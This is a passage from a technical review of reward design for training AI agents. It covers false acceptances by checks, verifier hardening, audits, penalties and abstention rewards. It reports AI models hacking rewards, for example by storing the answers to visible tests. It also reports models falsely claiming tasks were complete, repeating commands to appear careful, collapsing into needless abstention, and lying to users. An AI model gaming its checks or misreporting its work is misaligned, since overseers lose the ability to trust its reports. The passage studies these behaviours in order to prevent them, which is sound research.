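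On one problem, stronger tests cut the false-acceptance rate from 20.28% to 3.00%, but the share of correct solutions accepted also fell, from 100% to 80.52%. The difference between the two rates, t − a, therefore fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. With a 60% chance of finishing and a penalty of 0.2 for continuing, the gain from carrying on would fall from 0.28 to 0.27, so by this measure the stricter tests leave the incentive to finish almost unchanged.

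The stricter tests could still be better for training. In the *ZeroGUI* experiments with judge models, training with the judge that accepted the fewest failures produced the best agent, even though that judge rejected almost half of the successful runs.

Chambon and colleagues' training results show no clear benefit from the extra correctness tests. They trained three models with and without these tests and scored them on LiveCodeBench, a separate programming benchmark. The models trained with the extra tests scored 1.1 to 2.0 points lower, a difference that could easily be noise. Zhang also found little benefit from a stronger test suite in an experiment with small models and short Python exercises. The models in both experiments wrote one program per attempt, so neither experiment measured when a model decides to stop.

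### Partial credit

If a check requires every test to pass, a yen fix that changes two files earns the same zero reward as no fix at all. Rewarding the share of tests passed instead can favour the wrong patch.

In *CodeLift*, Xu and colleagues describe three problems with scoring an agent by how many tests pass. Several tests may cover one behaviour, which then counts several times. Most tests in a repository check existing features, so an agent can score well by leaving the code alone. Easy tests also count as much as hard ones.

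They compare two patches for an issue in pandas, a data-analysis library. The issue asked for a warning when a program uses any of three internal classes, and for those classes to be removed from a public list of names. An existing function for constructing blocks of data also had to keep working.

| Behaviour tested | *CodeLift* weight | Patch A: tests passed | Patch B: tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
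| Warnings | 0.375 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| List of names | 0.375 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Block construction | 0.250 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Other behaviour | 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| **Score from share of tests passed** | | **0.78** | **0.67** |
| **Score from *CodeLift*** | | **0.375** | **0.625** |

Patch A passes more tests, but only because three of them check the same kind of warning. Patch B gets two of the three behaviours right.

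To calculate the weights, *CodeLift* compares the results of several attempts at the same task. It groups tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches, and groups patches that pass exactly the same tests. If d_g is the fraction of patch groups that fail test group g, the weight of that test group is

w_g = d_g / Σ d_h,

where the sum covers all test groups. A test that every patch passes therefore gets no weight, and a test that few kinds of patch pass gets a lot. The weights change as the agent improves.

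When Xu and colleagues used the plain share of tests passed as the reward, their agent's performance collapsed. The average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress, and 58.3% of the positive credit went to patches that left the share of tests passed unchanged. An agent could do well under this reward by changing very little. *CodeLift* lowered that ratio of penalty to reward to 1.08. Its agent solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt, while an agent trained with all-or-nothing rewards solved 34.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be variation between runs.

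Partial credit rewards unfinished work, which reduces the extra reward for completing the last part. These success rates don't isolate that drawback. Suppose the tests cover all three files in the yen task, and an agent that has fixed two has a 60% chance of fixing the third, at a penalty of 0.2. A failed attempt leaves the agent's score unchanged. For *CodeLift*, suppose the sampled patches fix the checkout page alone, the checkout page and invoices, or all three files.

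| Reward | One file fixed | Two files fixed | All three fixed | Gain from trying the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests must pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | +0.40 |
| Equal credit for each file | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| *CodeLift* weights | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | +0.20 |

Equal credit removes the incentive to try the last file. *CodeLift* restores half of that incentive by giving the most weight to the test for the refund notices, since few patches fix them. All-or-nothing scoring gives the strongest incentive here, but it provides no training signal when every attempt fails. No weighting helps if the suite doesn't test the refund notices.

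*CodeLift* also scores the code at the points where the agent ran a self-test. In one run on the numerical library NumPy, the agent made a repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote it and broke five. Scoring only the final patch would have given both the repair and the rewrite an advantage of −0.52, discouraging both. *CodeLift* gave the repair +0.14 and the rewrite −0.52. Scoring these intermediate versions could teach an agent to stop once its work is correct, but Xu and colleagues report only success rates and broken tests, not when agents stopped.

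### Requiring evidence before the agent can stop

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, measures stopping directly. Under a system Liu calls Evidence-Carrying Termination, an agent must submit a certificate before it can end a task as complete. The certificate lists each required answer, the tool results that support it, and the calculation that produced it.

A fixed program compares the certificate with a record of the tool results and a list of required answers that the agent can't edit. It checks that no answer is missing and that each cited result exists, came from a successful call, and covers the right subject and dates. It then repeats the calculation. If any check fails, the agent has to continue. Confident wording has no effect because the program doesn't read the closing message.

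Liu tested this on invented data tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods. Runs started either with all the evidence in place or with some of it missing but recoverable. The main comparison covers 22 tasks, with three runs from each starting point. The alternatives were an existing controller with a permissive critic, and a language model that read the full record of the run.

| What decided whether the agent could stop | Stopped without support (incomplete start) | Finished with support (all runs) | Wrongly told to continue (complete start) |
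|---|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 40 of 66 | 92 of 132 | 0 of 66 |
| Model reading the full record | 18 of 66 | 64 of 132 | 21 of 66 |
| Evidence check | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 | 0 of 66 |

The evidence check eliminated unsupported stops without holding up agents that had finished. Compared with the controller, it prevented 40 unsupported stops but produced only five more supported completions, so most of the prevented stops became runs that never reached a supported answer. The runs allowed only four decisions and three extra tool calls, so a larger budget might have helped. The evidence check also used about 4,650 more tokens per run than the controller.

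The score was perfect partly because most of the planted faults were of kinds the program was built to catch. On three kinds of fault that Liu added later, the program still allowed no unsupported stops in 18 runs, while the controller allowed 6.

The program can enforce only the requirements on its list. If the list for the yen task mentioned only the checkout page, evidence about that page would be enough for the agent to stop. Liu did not train any agents with this check, and training could reward them for finding gaps in the list.

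### Inspecting the result after the run

Writing such a list is harder for an agent that operates a phone, and screenshots of the run may not show a judge the result. For example, if the task is to take two photos, the last screenshot may show only the camera app.

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a second agent to look for the evidence. A general language model reads the request and decides what to inspect, such as the photos most recently added to the gallery. The second agent opens the gallery and reports what it finds. The language model then compares that report with a summary of the original run and decides whether the task succeeded.

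Checking whether a task is finished is usually easier than doing it. On the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, the same agent completed 66.7% of the inspection tasks, taking 6.2 steps on average, and 53.6% of the original tasks, taking 14.7 steps on average. Across three phone benchmarks, *ProRe*'s verdicts were right 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record.

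The researchers also added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Failed runs accepted (a) | Successful runs accepted (t) |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 16% | 94% |
| Inspection guided by a simple rule | 6% | 85% |
| Full method with repeated inspection | 5% | 95% |

These rates are calculated from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts. Like stricter tests, inspection guided by a simple rule accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The full method had better evidence, so it accepted fewer failures without rejecting more successes.

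*ProRe* costs about 6 cents per task, roughly twelve times the estimate in *GUI-GENESIS* for a judge that reads the screen. Dai and colleagues used it to decide when an agent should retry a task, which raised one agent's success rate from 56.5% to 67.2%. They left reinforcement learning for future work and did not measure whether agents stopped too soon. An agent trained with this judge would gain less from hiding unfinished work off screen, if the language model chose to check there.

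### Repairing checks before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a check before any agent trains on it. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this process. They first moved the check into a separate workspace that the agent could not modify. One model then tried to earn the reward without doing the task, and a second model repaired the weakness the first had found. The cycle repeated up to 15 times.

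Each repair had to pass three tests. A reviewer had to confirm that it had not changed what the task required, known correct solutions still had to pass the repaired check, and a model with no knowledge of the repair had to be able to solve the task. The models that made the repairs were weaker than those that attacked the finished checks, because the aim was to prepare the checks for more capable future agents.

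The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks.

| Check | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that passed | Attacks that passed when the attacker could read the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate workspace only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Fully repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Repaired without validating the repairs | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

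Separating the workspaces gave much of the protection against an attacker who couldn't read the check. Further repairs helped against both kinds of attacker, but one who could read the check still succeeded most of the time. Skipping validation (last row) blocked a few more attacks but again increased false rejection, and honest attempts succeeded 20 points less often.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reveal a check's code, but it gives the agent many attempts and rewards any that pass, so the risk in training may be higher than the 12.1% for a single uninformed attack suggests. Zeng and colleagues did not test this by training an agent on the repaired checks.

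They also did not measure early stopping. Their attackers had instructions to earn the reward without completing the task, whereas an agent that stops early may have done the first part honestly. Separating the workspaces would not catch the one-file yen fix, which does not interfere with anything, but adding the missing test would. Developers could adapt the method by having the attacking model submit honest work with one requirement left out, then repairing every check that accepts it.

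### Comparing rewarded and held-out scores

Even a repaired check may have undiscovered weaknesses. A held-out check, which the agent can't see and which doesn't affect its reward, can reveal signs of them. If the reward rises during training while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the training check without doing more of the task.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used the same comparison to evaluate coding agents that had already been trained. Its 30 tasks range from a small program that reads a data format to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test does both in one query.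 The specification requires every combination, so a complete program should pass both sets.

The gap is

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out,

where each s is the share of tests passed. Nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points. Gaps also tended to be larger on larger tasks. The worst was 21 points for tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points for those with more than 25,000.

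Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an agent can also fail the held-out tests because combining features is hard. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which fits that explanation. Some cases are almost certainly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. In general, the gap measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the work, but doesn't identify the cause. The researchers did not measure whether agents stopped while they could still have improved their programs.

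Held-out tests stay independent only while they don't influence training or the choice of model. If developers add them to the reward, the agent learns to pass them. Using them to choose between models has a similar but weaker effect. Suppose ten models each complete 50% of tasks, and chance moves each measured score by about 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will average about 53%, although the chosen model is no better than the rest.

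Choosing models by their held-out test scores can also favour unfinished work. If the held-out tests for the yen task cover the checkout page and invoices, this favours a model that fixes those two files and ignores the refund notices. *SpecBench* provides some evidence that selection alone can have this effect. When the software around OpenAI's Codex agent kept whichever program had the best visible score, the gap was larger than with two other search methods. Another agent, OpenCode, showed the opposite pattern. Developers who select models with held-out tests need a further set of tests that they have not used for any decision.

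### Auditing accepted work

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that it is impossible in general to find false acceptances using only the data that training already produces, even with a complete record of attempts, scores and updates.

Suppose the yen check tests only the checkout page. The developer may have wanted only the one-file fix, or may also have wanted the invoices and refund notices corrected. The check gives the same rewards either way, so training produces the same record. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result in both cases, and it will be wrong in one. Moya and colleagues show that, for the same reason, no correction based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers.

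The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about what counts as correct. A judge that understands the request to fix yen amounts "wherever customers see them" has such information, so monitoring may still help. But the result means that developers can't rule out false acceptances by studying the rewards more closely.

Audits can supply the missing information. An audit checks an accepted answer properly and records whether it is correct. Moya and colleagues use these results to make the audited errors less likely, while adjusting the update so that it doesn't slow the growth in the overall acceptance rate. In their model, the check accepts every correct answer, so

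acceptance rate = rate of correct answers + rate of accepted errors.

If the correction leaves the left side unchanged, any reduction in accepted errors becomes an equal increase in correct answers.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint.

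| Training method | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | Not compared here | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | Not compared here | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. However, every error in the task took a similar form, so learning to avoid the audited ones probably helped with the rest. Unfinished agent work is more varied. The model also wrote single answers, so the experiment measured whether they were correct, not whether the model stopped too early.

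A simulation in the same paper suggests that developers should start auditing early. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, ordinary training still increased the rate of correct answers. At 30%, the rate rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

More simply, developers can take back the reward whenever an audit finds unfinished work. If they audit a random fraction ρ of accepted runs and the audits are always right, the effective false-acceptance rate falls from a to a(1 − ρ), while t stays the same. In the original yen example, stopping early pays when this rate is above 0.62. With a = 0.7, auditing about 12% of accepted runs would make carrying on the better choice. If training had raised a to 1, developers would need to audit about 38%.

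## Penalties for false claims of completion and rewards for honest reports

If developers only take back the reward when an audit finds a false claim of success, the agent ends up no worse off than if it had reported failure. Developers can also penalise the false claims they catch, reward honest reports of failure, or do both.

### When claiming success pays

Suppose an agent has stopped working and must choose what to report. Let p be the probability, given what the agent knows, that the task is done. An accepted claim of success earns a reward of 1. If the task is not done, the check catches the false claim with probability d, in which case the agent gets −λ. An honest report of failure earns h. For now, assume that the check accepts every true claim.

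A claim earns 1 unless the work is unfinished and the check notices. That happens with probability (1 − p)d and costs the agent 1 + λ. The average reward for claiming success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + λ), and claiming pays more than admitting failure when

p > 1 − (1 − h)/(d(1 + λ)).

With h = 0, three cases show how detection and the penalty interact:

| Share of false claims caught (d) | Penalty (λ) | Claiming pays when p exceeds |
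|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | −0.25 (so always) |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.5 |

If the check catches only 40% of false claims, a penalty equal to the reward is too small, because the agent still gains on average by claiming success when it knows it has not finished. A penalty four times the reward brings the confidence threshold for claiming success back to 0.5.

A larger penalty can make up for weak detection only up to a point. To keep the threshold at 0.5, the penalty must be 19 if the check catches a tenth of false claims, and 199 if it catches a hundredth. If the yen check tests only the checkout page, it never catches the one-file fix, so d is 0 for that fix and no penalty has any effect. A developer who measured an average d of 0.4 across many kinds of unfinished work could easily overlook this, and training would favour the kinds the check misses.

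False rejections also limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose the check wrongly rejects 5% of finished work. With a penalty of 19, an agent that is certain it has finished earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0 on average for saying so, the same as for admitting failure.

Even a small penalty can matter in GRPO. Without one, the agent learns nothing from a group of seven caught false claims and one honest failure, because all eight runs get the same reward. With a penalty of any size, the honest run gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The size of the penalty matters if one of the seven false claims passes. The honest run's advantage is then −0.38 with no penalty and +0.90 with a penalty of 1, although the accepted claim still gets +2.33.

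### Why paying for honest failure can make agents quit

Raising h makes honesty more attractive, but it also makes finishing less worthwhile. Suppose an agent with unfinished work can continue, at a penalty of c, with probability q of finishing. If the extra work fails, it reports the failure honestly. The gain from carrying on is

q(1 − h) − c,

so quitting pays when h > 1 − c/q. With a 60% chance of finishing and a penalty of 0.2, the limit is 0.67. With a 30% chance, it is 0.33.

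The reward for an honest report also has a lower limit. If caught claims carry no penalty, an agent that knows its work is unfinished earns a = 1 − d on average by falsely claiming completion, so the reward for honesty must exceed that. With the 60% chance, a reward between 0.4 and 0.67 works if the check accepts 40% of unfinished work. If the check accepts 70%, no reward works, because one large enough to make the agent honest would also make it quit.

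A penalty helps because it makes false claims of completion less rewarding without making it more rewarding to give up. If the check accepts 70% of unfinished work, accepted claims earn 1, and caught claims lose 4, then a false claim earns −0.5 on average. The agent does better to report failure honestly, even if that report earns nothing. This assumes that agents know whether they have finished. An agent that doubts its own work may respond to a large penalty by reporting failure on tasks it has completed.

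### Rewards for answering, abstaining and being wrong

Most experiments with such rewards use questions with known answers, so a program can catch nearly every error. In these experiments, "I don't know" takes the place of an honest report of failure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is the claim threshold with d = 1 and h = 0. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99.

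*TruthRL* (2025) uses the same scheme with a penalty of 1 and attributes its effect under GRPO to the comparison of responses within each group. A binary reward scores an abstention and a wrong answer the same, whereas the three-level reward gives the abstention a larger advantage. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can trade off accuracy against invented answers by adjusting the reward for abstaining.

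*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more extreme scheme, in which admitting uncertainty earns a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. With h = 1, the formula implies that a model should abstain unless it is certain. The trained model abstained less often than that, on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a set of science questions. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the easiest way for the model to earn the reward without changing much is to keep giving the answers it is confident about and abstain on the rest. The result of training therefore depends on how the model behaves at the start as well as on which behaviour earns the most reward.

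### How training can collapse into giving up

The starting point can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed three-level reward can drive a model into an irreversible "abstention trap" early in training. The model rarely answers correctly at that stage, so most of the groups of responses that teach it about abstaining contain only abstentions and wrong answers. Abstaining gets the higher reward in every such group, and the model stops trying before it has learned which questions it could answer.

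Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied this collapse in mazes. A small neural network could solve each maze within 50 steps for a reward of 1, or walk down a clear passage to a safe square for a smaller reward, h. Hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. With h = 0.4, training with GRPO soon produced an agent that always walked to the safe square, even though every maze had a solution.

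RLOO, a related method that compares each run with the average of the others, gave the same result at 0.4. The researchers tried other payments with it:

| Payment for reaching the safe square | Result with RLOO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The agent almost stopped using the safe square |
| 0.2 | Some success, then an early plateau |
| 0.3 or more | The agent always went to the safe square |

Training produced a useful agent only when the reward for ending at the safe square was below the agent's current success rate. A reward that suits a trained agent may therefore be far too high for an untrained one. Once nearly every run ends at that square, the agent has little to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks in proportion to the share of runs that still end differently.

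Their remedy changes what training maximises. The usual objective is the probability of success plus h times the probability of a safe fallback. They replace it with

(1 − h) log P(success) + h log P(no error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training still pushes the agent strongly toward success as successes become rare. The method still needs an occasional success to reinforce.

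They then trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with instructions for different levels of caution. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. Abstaining is a good result if the model could not have solved those problems, but a user would still receive far fewer answers.

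A version of Minesweeper in which a language model chose a square to reveal at each turn is closer to an agent's work. Revealing a mine ended the game and counted as an error, clearing the board counted as a success, and avoiding the mines without clearing the board counted as a fallback.

| Payment for a fallback | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
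| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.5, with RLOO | 0% | 0% |

When the fallback earned no reward, errors became more common late in the game. An agent unlikely to clear the board had nothing to gain from a safe move, so it took risky ones. A reward of 0.5 for the fallback reduced this risk-taking and raised success. Arora and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to keep the board in safer states, from which it could finish more often.

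All these experiments rely on a reward that detects every error. Hitting a mine always ends the game, but an agent that skips the invoices may pass the check. The researchers did not test coding agents or other long tasks because they lacked the computing power.

### Paying for a verdict that nobody can check

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards that can't detect one kind of false claim. In its central example, a model must decide whether a short Python program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which the checker can confirm. No set of tests can prove the answer "correct", since the program may still fail on an untested input. A model rewarded for answering "correct" is therefore also rewarded for that answer on every buggy program whose fault the tests miss.

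The reward pays b for "correct", without checking, and r for a valid counterexample. An invalid one earns nothing. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Let p now stand for the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. An honest attempt earns pr on average, so honesty should survive when

pr/b > 1.

One of their code models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so by this rule the reward for a valid counterexample must be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict.

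This simple rule ignores the correct programs, on which "correct" is the right answer. Training on those programs also makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on buggy ones. With a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step makes the model more honest, to a first approximation, when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the same success rate, weighted towards buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Programs on which it always gives the same verdict teach it nothing about which one to choose. The term κ is the pull from the correct programs, relative to the pull from the buggy ones:

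κ = s × (W_o × g)/(W_t × b).

W_o measures how unsettled the model's verdicts still are on correct programs, and W_t measures the same for buggy programs. The average reward the model loses by calling a correct program buggy is g. The coupling, s, measures how strongly an update on a correct program changes the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The researchers estimated s from the model's gradients, the directions in which training would change its parameters.

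Most of their evidence comes from a logic task with the same structure, in which a 3-billion-parameter model decided whether a goal followed from given facts and rules. They deliberately set the reward at b for an unproved claim that it did and r for a checked demonstration that it did not. They also trained two code models, and a smaller model on school mathematics, where it could abstain. Honesty here means how often the model gives the honest verdict on test items where the bluff would be false.

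Across seven combinations of task and starting model, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, defined as honesty of 20% or less. In some runs with pr/b slightly below 1, the model also stayed honest.

### Why checking the honest answer matters

To explain the runs that survived below the threshold, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that ignored the checker and rewarded honest verdicts at random, giving r with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The average reward was the same at the start, but producing better evidence did not increase the model's reward.

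In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every run with random rewards collapsed. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived and two ended between survival and collapse. On the easier logic task, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four runs with the checker fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to 68–85%. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the model's evidence must improve before bluffing crowds out its honest attempts.

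Slightly above the threshold, honesty falls at first because the pull from the other items, κ, starts strong and fades as the model settles on the right verdict for them. In the logic task, honesty dipped from 99% to 84–94% and then recovered to 94–98%. For the code models at a ratio of 1.25, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who looked only at the early results might abandon a reward that would eventually have worked.

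One code model avoided the dip when it trained only on buggy programs. After ten steps, it labeled 92% of buggy test programs as buggy, compared with 26% when training also included correct programs. But by step 30, it also labeled every correct program as buggy.

The same problem appears if honest verdicts earn too much. The push towards "buggy" then spreads to correct programs, where it is wrong. The researchers calculated that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2, and trained each code model once on either side of that ceiling:

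| | Qwen2.5-Coder | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs called correct, before training | 80% | 74% |
| The same, after training at a ratio of 2 | 79% | 78% |
| The same, after training at a ratio of 3 | 45% | 52% |
| Buggy programs called buggy, after training at a ratio of 3 | 93% | 87% |

An evaluation that included only buggy programs would have favoured the ratio of 3. For agents, the equivalent mistake would be testing honest reporting only on impossible tasks.

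Bottman and Oblomkov also tested a schedule that starts with a high reward and later lowers it. The high reward lets the model improve its evidence while honest attempts are still common. Developers can lower the reward once the model's new success rate, multiplied by the planned r/b, exceeds 1. On the harder logic task, models trained at an r/b of 0.92 from the start ended at 20–47% honesty. Runs that began with a model already trained to earn rewards only for valid evidence ended at 78–82% with the same r/b. These three runs all started from the same improved model, so they are less independent than three full repetitions.

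In the easier logic task, the collapsed models still had the information they needed. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, still ranked the two kinds of item with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. With its original cutoff, however, the classifier was wrong on 55–98% of the items for which the bluff was false. Training had shifted the models' internal activity towards the bluff without erasing the difference between the two kinds of item. An agent that falsely claims completion might likewise still keep track of what it left undone.

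Their experiment on school mathematics shows how a penalty can make a model quit needlessly. Before this training, the model answered about 70% of problems correctly. With a penalty of roughly 3 for a wrong answer, it kept answering, but with a penalty of roughly 9, it abstained on at least 97% of test problems. The larger penalty would suit a model that could pick out the few answers it was nearly sure of, but training taught this one to abstain on almost every problem instead.

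### What changes when an agent can keep working

Like the verdict "correct", an agent's claim that a task is done is hard to verify, because a check can find missing work but can seldom prove that nothing is missing. But an agent can support an honest report of failure with evidence. In the yen task, it could show that an invoice for ¥5,000 still reads ¥50. A program could confirm this, and the developer could reward the agent for reporting it.

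However, an agent can cause the failure it reports. Bottman and Oblomkov's model receives a program that is already buggy or correct, so a high r doesn't encourage it to add bugs. But suppose a lenient check gives a reward of 1 for every claim of success after the one-file fix. An honest report of failure would have to earn more than 1 to be the better option, and the agent could then earn more by leaving the invoices broken and reporting them than by repairing them. Developers would instead have to lower the reward for false claims through better detection and penalties.

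The experiments differ from agent training in other ways. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps. Each model stated its verdict at the start of a single answer, whereas an agent makes its claim after many actions and can do more work to make the claim true. Many of the results near the threshold also rest on one or two runs. The ratios of 1 and 2.2 therefore can't be applied directly to agents. The broader findings, that honesty can dip before it recovers and that a high reward for one verdict can lead models to give it in the wrong cases, seem more likely to carry over.

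### Penalties for ending a run early

Some developers penalise the ending itself instead of the claim. In *MobileGUI-RL*, a phone agent has up to 25 steps, and a judge model looks at the last few screenshots. If the judge decides that the run failed, the agent receives

−β × (1 − steps taken / 25),

where β is the largest possible penalty. An agent that gives up after 5 steps loses 0.8β, and one that gives up after 20 loses 0.2β.

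The penalty depends on the judge's verdict, so it discourages early endings only to the extent that the judge catches them. An unfinished run that the judge accepts avoids the penalty and earns the reward for success, which shrinks with every step within fixed limits. An agent that stops halfway can therefore earn more than one that completes the task, if the judge accepts both runs.

The formula can also penalise honest reports of failure, because it doesn't depend on whether the agent declares success or failure when it ends a run. On an impossible task, an agent that recognises the obstacle and reports it after 3 steps loses 0.88β, while one that continues needlessly until step 25 loses nothing.

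The reported results don't isolate the penalty's effect. When the developers replaced the reward with 1 for success and 0 for failure, success on AndroidWorld fell from 30.0% to 23.5% for the smaller agent and from 44.8% to 35.5% for the larger one. That change removed both the bonus for short successful runs and the penalty for early failures, and either could account for the difference. The paper does not report how often agents stopped early under each reward.

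### Penalties for going through the motions

Rewarding agents for careful work can teach them to only appear careful. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained coding agents with rewards for completing each stage of a plan, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix. A judge model helped decide whether an agent had met a stage's requirements. If a stage called for repeated attempts to fix and retest, an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times without changing anything.

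To prevent this, the researchers added a score of −1 or 0 for each step, which a program assigns by fixed rules. The rules penalise

- the third consecutive run of the same command
- commands that do nothing, such as a pause
- commands that only print fixed text
- scripts that only print fixed text
- steps before the last one that contain no action
- rerunning a command within a stage when nothing has changed.

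The score is never positive, so an agent can't accumulate reward by taking harmless steps. If all attempts at a task fail, or at least 75% succeed, a penalised step gets a total reward of −1 or lower, even in a successful run. For other tasks, every step gets only the reward for the run's outcome, so the rules have no effect.

In a 30-step training experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model, the agent solved 56.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when trained with this score and 49.4% when trained without it. Without the score, repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with it. The agent trained with the score showed almost none of the penalised behaviour. Each agent appears to have been trained only once, so the difference in success is less certain than the change in behaviour.

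The rules work because a program can recognise an empty action without knowing whether the task is finished. But because they look only for empty actions, they can't detect a premature stop that contains none, such as the one-file yen fix. The penalty could still help indirectly by making it harder for an agent to persuade a judge by appearing to test its work. It might also discourage some legitimate repetition, such as rerunning a test that fails only occasionally.

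### Rewarding agents for admitting defeat

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the earlier reasoning model o3 sometimes said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. While training GPT-5's reasoning version, OpenAI gave it tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks were too large to complete or needed network access that was unavailable. In other tasks, a browsing tool returned errors, or a user asked about an image that was not there.

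OpenAI then tested both models in similar situations:

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

The rate fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the situations used in training. The two models also differ in many other ways, and the card gives no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the reward, so it's unclear how much of the improvement the reward caused.

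Outside those test situations, in conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' written reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI estimated that the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and that 81% of its flags were correct. The flags cover many kinds of deception, some minor, so the 4.8% and 2.1% figures are not rates of false completion claims.

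The card does not report whether GPT-5 also gave up more often on tasks that were hard but possible. Rewarding an agent for admitting that it can't complete impossible tasks works only if training also includes difficult tasks that it can finish, and rewards it more for finishing them than for giving up. Otherwise, the agent could learn to stop at any obstacle.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card repeats the deception tests and adds one for requesting unnecessary confirmations, a behaviour that OpenAI had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. These requests delay work the agent could already do. Rewarding agents for admitting difficulty might encourage such requests, but there is no evidence that it did so here.

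Agents can also become too reluctant to accept failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took disapproved actions and sometimes lied to users, far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, it did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI attributed this partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". Even if a developer has trained one model to admit defeat, its successors evidently may not do the same.

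### Paying for a separate confession

A reward for honestly reporting failure competes with the reward for finishing the task. OpenAI tested a way to separate the two in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The model gives its normal answer, which is rewarded as usual. It is then prompted to write a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved, judges whether it achieved each item, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession changes the reward for the answer.

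In the yen task, the agent would keep its reward for the accepted one-file fix and earn more for listing the invoices and refund notices as unfinished. It would therefore have no reason to hide the unfinished work.

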